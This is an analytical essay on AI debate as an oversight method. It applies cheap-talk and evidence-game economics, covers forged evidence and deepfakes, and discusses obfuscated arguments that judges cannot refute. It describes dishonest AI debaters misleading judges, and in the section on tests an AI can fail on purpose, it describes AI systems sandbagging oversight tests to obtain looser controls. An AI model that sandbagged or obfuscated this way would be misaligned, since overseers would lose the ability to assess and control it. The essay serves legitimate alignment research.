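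Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that even heavily biased experts can be led to report truthfully when the decision has several dimensions. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, illustrate this with a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education and a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military. The policymaker uses the left-wing analyst's report to set military spending and the right-wing analyst's report to set education spending. Neither analyst can increase spending on a favoured cause by lying, so both tell the truth, however biased they are.

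The arrangement can fail, however, if spending can't be negative. The two reports may then add up to more than the budget, and the policymaker needs a response to such contradictions that gives neither analyst a reason to create one. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when biases are large, such a response exists only if the biases point in similar directions, which rules out analysts who want exactly opposite things.

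Debaters who want only to win are extremists in Krishna and Morgan's sense. They also disagree on the only issue either cares about, so the judge has no second dimension on which to trust one of them.

### Why competition alone reveals nothing

Irving and colleagues define debate as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose Alice argues that an answer is right and Bob argues that it is wrong. Both know the truth but care only about winning. The judge sees only their words, and each debater could say the same things whether the answer was right or wrong. The judge uses a rule that assigns every possible transcript a probability that Alice wins.

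Under these assumptions, Alice's chance of winning is the same whether she is right or wrong. This follows directly from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

1. A strategy is a complete plan for what to say in response to anything the opponent says. The debaters have the same strategies available whether Alice is right or wrong.
2. Any pair of strategies produces a transcript, and the judge's rule gives Alice the same chance of winning with that transcript whatever the truth. The debaters therefore play the same game in both cases.
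3. By the minimax theorem, a finite zero-sum game has a single value, v. Alice has a strategy, which may involve choosing at random, that wins with probability at least v whatever Bob does. Bob has one that holds her to at most v.
4. In equilibrium, Alice can't win less often than v, because she would switch to her guaranteed strategy, and she can't win more often, because Bob would switch to his. She therefore wins with probability v in both cases.

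If the answer is right half of the time, the judge's verdict is correct with probability ½v + ½(1 − v), which is ½ for any v. Otherwise, the judge can do no better than to always pick the side that was more likely to be right before the debate.

For example, Alice argues that a bridge is safe, and Bob argues that it is not. Each can rely on either figures or expert testimony, and can freely invent either. The table shows how often Alice wins under the judge's rule.

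| | Bob uses figures | Bob uses testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Alice uses figures | 90% | 50% |
| Alice uses testimony | 30% | 70% |

If Alice chooses between the two by tossing a coin, she wins 60% of the time against either of Bob's choices. If Bob uses figures a quarter of the time, she wins 60% of the time whatever she does. The value of the game to Alice under this rule is therefore 0.6, an advantage she has whether or not the bridge is safe.

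Choosing a better rule doesn't help the judge, because the proof applies to every rule. If the judge began to reward figures because honest debaters tended to use them, dishonest debaters would use them too. Longer debates don't help either, since a strategy can cover any finite number of turns. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) includes a similar result for a model of conflict in which every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate as much as possible. In that model, adding any finite number of rounds of cheap talk doesn't make the messages informative.

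The debaters might still happen to be honest. If the judge ignored them completely, for example, they would lose nothing by telling the truth. But Barton points out that when senders' preferences don't depend on the truth, nothing the receiver does can make them strictly prefer an informative strategy to an uninformative one. In training, the reward would therefore not favour honesty even if it appeared by chance.

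### What has to depend on the truth

A debate between such debaters can therefore inform the judge only if the truth affects which arguments they can make or what they gain by making them. This could happen if their claims are checked, if only the honest side can make a certain argument, or if the debaters dislike lying.

Suppose the debate ends with a disagreement over a claim that settles the question, and the judge's check of that claim is wrong with probability ε. If the judge always follows the check, the value of the game is 1 − ε when Alice is right and ε when she is wrong. Verdicts are therefore correct 90% of the time when ε is 10%, and the check is useless when ε reaches 50%.

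Not every debate will reach a claim that the judge can check. If a share λ of them do, and the judge decides the others on words alone, Alice wins with probability

λ(1 − ε) + (1 − λ)v when she is right, and
λε + (1 − λ)v when she is wrong.

Alice's chance of winning is λ(1 − 2ε) higher when she is right than when she is wrong. With v = 0.6 from the bridge example, ε = 0.1 and half of debates reaching a check (λ = 0.5), she wins 75% of the time when she is right and 35% when she is wrong. If she is right half of the time, 70% of verdicts are correct. The value of the purely verbal debate, v, doesn't affect that percentage, because it adds the same amount to her chance of winning whether she is right or wrong.

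In practice, the debaters influence both λ and ε. A dishonest debater has reason to lower λ by making claims too vague to check, and to raise ε by confusing the judge. How often judges make such errors is an empirical question.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) builds a check of this kind into its mathematical framework for debate. The debaters' rewards depend on the transcript and on the result of an experiment the judge performs, so the facts can affect who wins only through the experiment. In one example, two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear. The other answers that it is a collar on a white cat. The debaters continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and the judge looks at it.

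The judge would learn little about the picture from one pixel chosen at random. The debaters make the check more useful by directing it to a point on which one of them must be wrong. Kovařík and Carey consider a simplified version in which debaters state individual facts and the judge can test one of those statements. They argue that lying does not help a debater, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test and penalise it.

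However, true statements do not guarantee a correct verdict. Kovařík and Carey prove that a debate in which each side can state N facts reaches the right answer if that answer depends on at most N facts. If it depends on N + 1, the verdict can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a machine works only if all its parts work, and they all do. The debater who says the machine works has to state that each part works, while the opponent only needs to talk about something else until the debate ends.

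An argument that only the honest side can make changes the game more directly. In the bridge example, suppose Alice can show an inspection certificate that wins 80% of the time whatever Bob says, but only if the bridge is safe. The value is then 0.8 for safe bridges and still 0.6 for unsafe ones. If Alice can forge the certificate with no effort, the value is 0.8 in both cases, and the judge again learns nothing. Easy fabrication therefore does harm by letting the dishonest side use the honest side's arguments. The dishonest side can't do this with valid mathematical proofs, because false statements have none, but the judge has to be able to recognise a valid proof.

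Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, also describes a difference in what the two sides can do. They hope that if the claim is true, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every equilibrium. The minimax argument implies that this hope depends on the claim and not on competition alone.

The same argument limits what a dislike of lying can achieve. Let k be the largest drop in the chance of winning that a debater would accept to avoid lying, so k = 0.05 means five percentage points. When Alice is wrong, she can still use the strategy that guarantees her v, so she wins at least v − k of the time. When Bob is wrong, he can still hold her to at most v + k. Her chance of winning is therefore at most 2k higher when she is right than when she is wrong. If she is right half of the time, at most 50% + k of verdicts are correct,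 or 55% when k = 0.05.

The same bound holds if k is a fabrication cost. Verdicts therefore approach a coin toss as that cost approaches zero, provided nothing else depends on the truth. The third premise of the argument from cheap fabrication, that debate depends on the cost of lying, is correct for a purely verbal debate but false if the judge has a reliable check.

A slight preference for honesty can achieve much more in other settings. *Implementation with Evidence*, by Kartik and Tercieux, studies a planner who designs rules for people who know something the planner does not. If those people have even small preferences for honesty, any outcome the planner might want satisfies the paper's condition, which is necessary, and in many economic settings also sufficient, for achieving that outcome. The bound above rules out anything similar for two debaters who compete for a single verdict.

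Good intentions can reduce communication. Barton describes a salesperson whose persuasion works only if the buyer risks a costly mistake. A salesperson who cares slightly about the buyer will not cause that mistake, so in the only remaining equilibrium the buyer learns nothing.

### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

Developers train language models to be honest, so real debaters may not be indifferent to the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models argue better for positions they hold. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a doctor should perform an operation that the patient's insurance will not cover. They asked four models for their view on each question several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which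 every model answered consistently.

The models then debated each other in front of a weaker model, arguing both for and against their own views. Carro and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings (a measure of strength borrowed from chess), one for arguing for its own view and one for arguing against it. All four models had a higher rating when they argued for their own view. Consultants also won more often when they believed what they were arguing. Carro and colleagues take these results as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

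If the result holds generally, the assumption that debaters are indifferent is too strong. But the judge's own opinions may explain part of the result. When both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same position in 84.5% of the debates on a given question, regardless of who defended it. If the judge shared the debaters' views, the debaters would have won more often when defending what they believed, even if they argued equally well for both sides. Carro and colleagues also had another model compare individual arguments without telling it which ones the author believed. It rated the arguments that went against the author's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

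In debates where the two sides took turns, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second. This happened in nearly every pairing of models, even though each debater argued both positions and spoke both first and second. Kovařík and Carey recommend watching for such effects. They argue that if reversing the order changes the result significantly, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth.

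The questions had no correct answers, so the study could not measure whether debaters' advantage in arguing for what they believed led to more accurate verdicts. A debater that believed something false would presumably have the same advantage in defending it. Carro and colleagues also did not train the models to win. A reward for winning would favour debaters that learn to argue as well against their beliefs as for them.

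The models' choice of sides suggests that their beliefs had limited influence when they were trying to persuade. Carro and colleagues described a judge whose character clashed with the model's view, such as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice, and then let the model choose which position to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to prefer, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they knew nothing about the judge. Two of the models switched more often in debate than in consultancy, and the other two did the opposite, so having an opponent did not consistently keep them faithful to their beliefs.

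## Evidence that can be withheld, and evidence that can be forged

The inspection certificate in the bridge example helped the judge because only an honest debater had one to show. Economists call this hard evidence, which its holder can withhold but can't forge. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the case file contains. The file limits what the prosecutor can show the jury.

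Hard evidence may prove only part of the truth. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts defined a verifiable message as a set of possibilities that includes the true one, and *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) uses the same definition. If a machine scored 4 out of 5 on a test, its owner can prove that it scored exactly 4, or only that it scored at least 3, but can't prove that it scored 5.

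### Why sellers disclose bad news

In 1981, Milgrom and Sanford Grossman separately showed that hard evidence can lead senders to reveal the whole truth, even when they would rather hide it. Suppose used machines are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000, all equally common. Every seller has a certificate of the machine's true value and can show it or withhold it. Buyers pay what they expect a machine to be worth.

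1. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would pay the average, $3,000. Owners of $4,000 and $5,000 machines would do better by showing theirs.
2. The machines left without certificates would then be worth $2,000 on average, so owners of $3,000 machines would show theirs too.
3. The average would fall to $1,500, and owners of $2,000 machines would follow.
4. Only $1,000 machines would remain, so a seller who showed nothing would reveal the machine's value anyway.

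Economists call this unravelling. It works without fines and costs honest sellers nothing, but it depends on buyers assuming the worst about a seller who stays silent.

That assumption is reasonable only if every seller has a certificate. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews models in which senders may have no evidence and can't prove that they have none, and unravelling fails in all of them. Suppose that of 80 sellers, 50 have certificates, ten for each value, and 30 have never had their machines tested. The untested machines are worth $3,000 on average. In equilibrium, the owners of certified $1,000 and $2,000 machines stay silent, so buyers can't distinguish them from the owners of untested machines. Buyers pay $2,400 for any machine offered without a certificate, which is the average value of the 20 concealed and 30 untested machines. Honest sellers of untested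 machines therefore receive $600 less than their machines are worth on average.

The damage can be greater when the receiver can only accept or reject. In Jiang's main example, an aircraft manufacturer wants a regulator to approve a design that is equally likely to be good or bad. If the design is bad, the manufacturer has evidence of failures two-thirds of the time. The regulator gains 1 by approving a good design and loses 2 by approving a bad one, so it approves only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the design is good.

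If manufacturers disclosed every failure, three-quarters of the remaining designs would be good and the regulator would approve them. But if silence led to approval, every manufacturer with bad evidence would stay silent, and only half of the designs would be good. In equilibrium, the regulator therefore rejects every design, including the good ones. A small reward for disclosure barely helps. If disclosing a failure earned the manufacturer 1% of what an approval is worth, manufacturers would disclose three-quarters of their failures, but the regulator would approve only 1% of designs submitted without bad evidence.

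### What a rival adds

Milgrom and Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition between informed parties can replace the receiver's scepticism. Suppose a naive buyer pays $3,000 for any machine without a certificate. If only the seller provides information, the buyer overpays for every machine worth less than $3,000. If a rival who wants the price to be low also has copies of the seller's certificates, the seller shows any certificate above $3,000 and the rival shows any below it. The buyer then learns the value of every certified machine without having to infer anything from silence.

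The rival also solves the problem of untested machines. When neither side shows a certificate, the machine is either untested or worth exactly $3,000, so $3,000 is the right price on average. In the aircraft example, a competitor with access to the failure records would publish them, and the regulator could approve the remaining designs. This is a stronger case for debate than cheap talk offers, because a dishonest debater gains nothing by withholding a document that its opponent can produce.

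However, the rival will disclose evidence only if it gains enough by doing so. According to *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, competing parties typically never reveal everything when reporting is costly, and the decision-maker may sometimes do better by barring one of them from reporting. In the machine market, suppose showing a certificate costs either side $1,500, and each side gains a dollar for every dollar it moves the price in its favor. The seller then shows certificates only for $5,000 machines, and the rival only for $1,000 machines. All the others sell for $3,000, because correcting a $1,000 error isn't worth $1,500. In a debate, the limited number of turns has a similar effect, because a debater who uses a turn to correct a small error can't use it for something else.

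Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, showed that when speakers have conflicting interests, a receiver can learn the truth even if the speakers can prove rather little. The receiver believes a claim unless someone refutes it. This works if, for every false claim, someone who would lose if the receiver believed it has evidence against it.

Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, describe a case in which the party that holds the evidence has a reason to withhold it. A government wants to approve a building project if the threat to the environment is low, shrink it if the threat is medium and scrap it if the threat is high. The construction firm always wants the project approved, and an environmental group always wants it scrapped. If the threat is high, both can prove it. If it is medium, the firm has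 a report proving that the threat is not low, but the group has no evidence.

Suppose the threat is medium. The firm claims that it is low, and only the firm has the report that would refute this. The group claims that it is high. Nobody can refute that directly, but the government can dismiss it because the group could have proved it if it were true. The government still can't tell a medium threat from a low one, because the firm hides its report. If the group had a copy, it could refute the firm's claim. Banerjee and his co-authors show that even without that copy, a planner who can also impose fines could recover the truth, because the available evidence differs between a medium threat and a low one. If the evidence were the same, no procedure could distinguish them, since neither party's preferences depend on the truth.

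### Tests that an AI can fail on purpose

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the idea of hard evidence to AI systems whose aims and abilities are unknown to their overseer. They rank systems by what each can prove, so system A ranks at least as high as system B if A can pass every test that B can. A can then pose as B by deliberately failing some tests, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a less capable B can't pose as A. Bergemann and his co-authors describe this as verification by certificates that a system can withhold but not counterfeit.

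Their first result is a revelation principle. Whatever an overseer can achieve with any system of tests, messages and rewards, it can also achieve by asking the AI to report what it is and making honesty and obedience the AI's best choice. The proof requires that if an AI of type A can pass for type B, and B can pass for C, then A can also pass for C. Unforgeable certificates guarantee this.

Their result on sandbagging depends more directly on the ban on counterfeits. Suppose an AI decides what fraction of a budget to spend. The right fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the AI wants to spend b more than that. The overseer doesn't know the right fraction and can only cap spending. The best cap for a sufficiently capable system is 1 − b, because a tighter cap blocks too much useful spending and a looser one allows too much waste.

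Suppose two systems are equally common. The weaker one can spend at most 0.8 and has a bias of 0.4, and the stronger one can spend up to 1 and has a bias of 0.1. The overseer wants to cap the weaker system at 0.6 and the stronger one at 0.9. This works with honest certificates, because the stronger system has no reason to act weak and the weaker one can't prove that it is strong. If the weaker system could fake a high score, it would take the looser cap. The overseer would then have to give both systems the same cap. The best shared cap would be about 0.71, which is too loose for the weaker system and too tight for the stronger one.

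If bias instead rises with capability, hard evidence does not help, because the stronger system needs the tighter cap and can avoid it by underperforming. Bergemann and colleagues prove that in this case testing gives the overseer no advantage over a single cap for all systems. Several of their other results, including those on designing rewards, hold without unforgeable certificates.

The assumption that capability can't be faked is plausible for many tests, but not all. A model that saw a test's answers during training can look more capable than it is.

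### When forgery has a price

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models the range between the extremes of hard evidence and cheap talk by letting a sender lie at a cost. Suppose a company knows its true safety score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and reports a score to a regulator. The regulator wants to act on the true score, but the company wants the regulator to act as if it were 0.5 higher. Overstating the score by x costs the company kx², where k sets the cost of lying. Solving Kartik's equations for this case gives the following results.

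| Cost of lying, k | Companies whose reports reveal their true score | Largest exaggeration among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | the lowest 92% | 0.05 |
| 1 | the lowest 39% | 0.40 |
| 0.25 or less | none | – |

All the other companies claim a perfect score. Even the companies whose claims reveal their true scores exaggerate, apart from those with the very lowest score. The regulator knows how much each company exaggerates and corrects for it, so it isn't fooled. But because of that correction, a company that reported its true score would look worse than it is, so companies pay to exaggerate even though they gain nothing by it.

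The reports become worthless at k = 0.25, well before the penalty for lying reaches zero. Kartik shows that reports become worthless while lying is still penalized whenever the bias is larger than 1/4. With a smaller bias, the company can still communicate something at any value of k, as in cheap talk.

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a receiver who can design the test. In one example, a car maker fits its cars with a device that lowers emissions during a regulator's tests. Suppose approval is worth $1 million to the car maker and faking costs $100,000 per gram. The regulator can set the pass mark 10 grams below the legal limit. A car exactly at the limit would then need $1 million of faking to pass, and a dirtier car would need more than approval is worth. Legal cars that miss the pass mark can fake the difference for less. As a result, every illegal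 car fails and every legal car passes, though many of the legal ones cheat.

If faking costs only $50,000 per gram, the pass mark would have to be 20 grams below the limit. Suppose no car can be more than 15 grams below the limit, so the regulator sets the pass mark there. The maker of a car 1 gram over the limit can then fake the necessary 16 grams for $800,000 and make a profit of $200,000. To remove the incentive to cheat, the regulator approves such cars 20% of the time when their makers don't cheat. If faking becomes cheaper still, the regulator also has to reject some legal cars. Once faking is free, the test is useless unless the regulator can detect falsification.

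In this model, a regulator does worse by insisting on a test that nobody would want to cheat on than by allowing for cheating. The revelation principle that Bergemann and colleagues prove for hard evidence therefore doesn't extend to evidence that is moderately difficult to forge.

Barton is more hopeful about easy forgery. In Barton's model of weakly verified disclosure, each piece of evidence rules out one possibility, and the sender can fabricate any piece with only a very small loss in payoff. This loss can stabilise partly informative equilibria that would otherwise collapse when the sender's preferences varied slightly. For example, a broker who earns a fee on every trade profits whether the client buys or sells, so the broker can give useful advice about which to do. A tiny loss from fabrication is enough to keep such advice informative when the broker's preferences vary slightly.

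This doesn't help a judge picking the winner of a purely verbal debate, where verdicts still approach chance as the effort needed to fabricate evidence approaches zero.

Forgery can also be easy to carry out and easy to detect. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) give the receiver a detector that sometimes sounds an alarm when the sender lies, and sometimes when the sender is honest. Messages are cheap talk if the alarms are random and hard evidence if the detector is perfect. Lying itself carries no penalty anywhere between these extremes. They find that a detector tuned to catch more lies encourages more honesty than one tuned to avoid false alarms.

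### The machine market with forged certificates

Suppose all sellers in the machine market have certificates again, but anyone can forge one for any value at a fixed cost. Buyers can't recognise a forgery, and they still assume that a seller who shows no certificate has a $1,000 machine.

| Cost of forging | Who forges | What buyers pay for a certified machine |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 or more | nobody | its true value |
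| $2,000 | owners of $1,000 machines | $2,000 or $3,000 for certificates of those values, about $3,333 for a $4,000 or $5,000 certificate |
| $1,000 or less | owners of $1,000 and $2,000 machines | $3,000 for any certificate in use |

When forging costs $2,000, the forgers split between the two best certificates until buyers pay the same for both. When it costs $1,000 or less, enough sellers forge $4,000 and $5,000 certificates to bring the price of both down to $3,000, the same as for an honest $3,000 certificate, so the owner of a $5,000 machine loses $2,000. Buyers learn nothing useful from any of these certificates, and the result is the same as if nobody had one, except that the forgers have paid for theirs.

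If certificates can be forged, a rival with a copy of the genuine one may no longer be able to help the buyer. The buyer would see two contradictory certificates, and the rival could have forged one as easily as the seller could. Competition protects the buyer against hidden evidence, but against forged evidence only if the rival can show which certificate is fake.

### What protects each kind of evidence

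Even evidence that takes some effort to forge can lose its value, so a judge needs to know what makes evidence hard to fake. The table ranks common kinds of evidence from best to least protected against forgery.

| Evidence | Protection against forgery | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | A program rejects any invalid step | The formal statement may not match the question |
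| Code that the judge can run | The judge sees the result | The tests may miss the case that matters |
| Quotation from a text the judge holds | The judge can compare it with the text | It may leave out the context, or the text may be wrong |
| Digitally signed record | A forger needs the signer's secret key | The signer may have recorded something false |
| Image, recording or unsigned document | A convincing imitation takes skill or effort | AI can supply both |
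| Testimony | Witnesses risk punishment or their reputation | A witness with nothing to lose can say anything |

Proofs, code and quotations stay reliable even if a debater can effortlessly produce a million false ones, because the false ones fail when checked. Somebody other than the debaters has to check them, as Arnesen and colleagues did with quotations, because a debater's own report of what a program printed is only testimony.

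Computer-checked proofs are the clearest example of evidence that can be credible even if it took little effort to produce. Suppose an AI company announces that its model has settled a famous conjecture and publishes the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Readers don't need to know whether the company had something to gain, and the proof would be just as convincing if the model had written it in a second.

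Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what it should. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so "2 − 3 = 0" is a theorem about natural numbers. Someone who overlooks this convention could prove a formula that looks like the intended claim but means something else. For a conjecture about how quickly an algorithm can solve a problem, the formal statement has to define the problem, the algorithm and its running time correctly. A dishonest debater that can't forge a proof may therefore try to prove a statement that doesn't match the question. Comparing the statement with the question usually takes far less work than checking a long proof, but the person doing it has to understand both. Many questions people would want a debate to settle, such as whether a policy is wise, have no formal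 statement.

### Deepfakes and the courts

Recordings used to be strong evidence because few people could fake them well. Fallis (2021), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that realistic fake videos reduce how much information videos carry. A video is evidence of an event to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. Suppose a video of an official taking a bribe turns up in 50% of cases where the official took one and 1% of cases where the official didn't. For a viewer who thought guilt and innocence equally likely, the video raises the probability of guilt to 98%. If fakes become easier to make and the 1% rises to 25%, the same video raises it to only 67%, even if the video is genuine.

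Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, is concerned that deepfakes undermine testimony as well as recordings. Recordings can settle a dispute between witnesses, and people speak more carefully when they know a recording might contradict them. Deepfakes weaken both effects. If Rini is right, when one kind of evidence becomes easy to fabricate, other kinds also become less reliable, even where nobody has forged anything.

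One reply is that viewers can rely on where a video came from instead of how it looks. Harris (2021) argues in *Video on Demand* that the evidential power of video has always come partly from its source, so even a very realistic video may fail to convince people who distrust whoever supplied it. Cameras can support this trust by digitally signing what they record. A forger then needs the camera's secret key, and better image generation doesn't make that easier to obtain. But a signature can't show that a scene wasn't staged, and a signing camera can film a screen that is playing a fake. Most existing recordings are also unsigned, so rejecting all unsigned footage would throw out a great deal of genuine evidence.

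Courts accept much weaker proof of origin. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognises the speaker's voice can be enough, although AI can now clone voices. Rule 902 lets an expert certify that a digital copy matches the original file, but this doesn't show that the original is genuine.

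In 2025, the committee that advises on these rules considered a draft aimed at deepfakes and decided to hold it in reserve. The draft would have required the party challenging an item to first present evidence of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have had to show that it was more likely than not authentic. This requirement makes it harder to dismiss genuine recordings just by calling them fake, but the victim of a good forgery has to find evidence that it was fabricated.

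Courts can compensate for weak authentication by questioning witnesses and punishing deception. In September 2025, Judge Victoria Kolakowski in California dismissed a housing dispute, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. A judge in an AI debate usually can't question the person who supposedly made a recording. Unless the judge can trace the recording to a source independently of the debaters, it is little more reliable than the word of the debater who supplied it.

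## Whether refuting a false argument is cheaper than making it

Debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this meant that a lie takes more effort to write than to refute, it would be false when fabrication takes almost no effort, because refutation also takes some. Debate instead requires the honest debater to have enough resources to refute whichever lie the dishonest debater chooses.

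Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe, but persuasiveness is a poor measure of how much work it takes to find a flaw.

### Narrowing a dispute to one small claim

Irving and colleagues expect refutation to be manageable because a debate can narrow a large disagreement to a small one. They illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't test them all. Alice must split her total into two parts, and Bob chooses which part to dispute.

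1. Alice says that there are 15 primes from 1 to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second.
2. Alice says that there are 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100. The second range has only 4, so Bob disputes that one.
3. After a few more splits, Alice has to claim that a particular number, such as 99, is prime. The judge divides 99 by 3, and Bob wins.

Wherever Alice puts her error, her counts have to add up to 26, so at least one of them is always wrong. Each split halves the range, so seven splits are enough for the numbers up to 100, and 100 splits are enough for the numbers up to 2^100, which is more than 10^30. If Alice tells the truth throughout, Bob can't win.

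The same method works for a long calculation. Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

### What debaters with unlimited computing power could settle

To find out which questions this method can settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, such a judge can answer questions in the class P. If an AI can give it a proof to check, it can also settle questions in NP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that is easy to check. Letting an opponent respond extends the range further, and so does each additional turn.

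If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is which player would win a board game with a limited number of moves if both played perfectly.

The proof is short. Computer scientists already knew that the answer to any question q in PSPACE is "yes" exactly when a statement of this form is true:

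there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Here H is the judge's program, Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and Bob chooses the rest. If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob says, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice says.

The theorem assumes that both debaters find their best moves, which may take unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which of Alice's two counts is wrong. The fastest prime-counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the largest number in the range, or about 10^150 steps for 300-digit numbers. They describe the theorem as an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

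### Finding an answer and finding a flaw

Checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, which might suggest that refuting a false argument is easy. In the logic problem 3-SAT, the task is to set n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three specified settings. Anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the list, but there are 2^n combinations to search. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including 3-SAT, can be solved in polynomial time.

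The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the stronger conjecture that every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)), ignoring constants. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, but the running time is still far from polynomial.

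Finding solutions is no easier in practice, either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that the algorithm still searches exhaustively on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

The gap between finding a solution and checking it helps the judge against some lies. If a debater falsely claims that a set of switches has a solution, the judge can ask to see it, and the debater can't fabricate one that passes the check. The same gap can make other lies hard to refute. If the debater falsely claims that there is no solution, the honest debater can refute this only by finding one, which may take an exhaustive search. The lie takes one sentence, but the honest debater may never find the solution that refutes it, even though the judge could check that solution quickly.

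An honest debater who can't find a solution may not know whether one exists. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can justify it. It is worse when the honest debater knows that a conclusion is false but can't say where the argument for it goes wrong.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics problems before judges who had answered all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters could avoid precise answers, or make an ambiguous statement and later pick whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers introduced a structured format and a form of cross-examination. A copy of an AI debater that had not seen the rest of the debate would answer questions about the debater's earlier statements.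 For human debaters, a teammate could take the copy's place.

The researchers found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments known to contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics problem they were studying. The arguments branched into many sub-claims, and the early branches didn't indicate which half contained the mistake.

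Honest arguments looked much the same. Two written out for comparison had around 30 sub-claims each before they were half complete, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a sub-claim to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano reported examples rather than success rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their work shows that the problem can arise in ordinary scientific arguments, but not how often it does.

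They explain the problem with an example about prime numbers. Mathematicians can prove that a number has factors without finding them. Fermat's little theorem implies that dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1 if 91 were prime. The remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 = 7 × 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which builds on this idea, works quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits. But nobody has published an efficient method for factoring the product of two large random primes.

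In a slightly simplified version of the example, the dishonest debater claims that such an N is prime.

1. Both debaters run the test and learn that N has factors. One of its two prime factors must be smaller than √N.
2. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to √N into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false.
3. The honest debater has to dispute one of them. A debater who could reliably tell which was false, split after split, would be able to factor N, so the honest debater can only guess.
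4. The dishonest debater splits the disputed range again, and they continue until they reach a single number. If N has 617 digits, this takes about a thousand splits. Unless the honest debater guessed right every time, the number isn't a factor of N. The judge confirms this with one division, and the dishonest debater wins.

The debate about counting primes also halved a range at each step. Bob won that one because he could work out which half contained the error.

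The honest debater can object that the Miller–Rabin test proves N has a factor, so the dishonest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. But the dishonest debater can claim that the proof that the test works also contains a mistake. A judge who dismisses such complaints will accept obfuscated arguments, while a judge who accepts them will reject long honest arguments, because anyone can make the same complaint about any long argument.

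Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular lie would succeed in practice. The judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof, so failing to find a factor means little. They worry more about arguments where the judge has no such clue, like the ones about physics.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the general problem. If neither debater knows which step is wrong, the honest one has to check them all, and the debate no longer saves any work. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust conclusions only on questions in the class MA, where an AI can write out a complete proof of reasonable length and a judge who can use random numbers can check it. MA is a much smaller class than PSPACE, and checking such a proof doesn't require an opposing debater.

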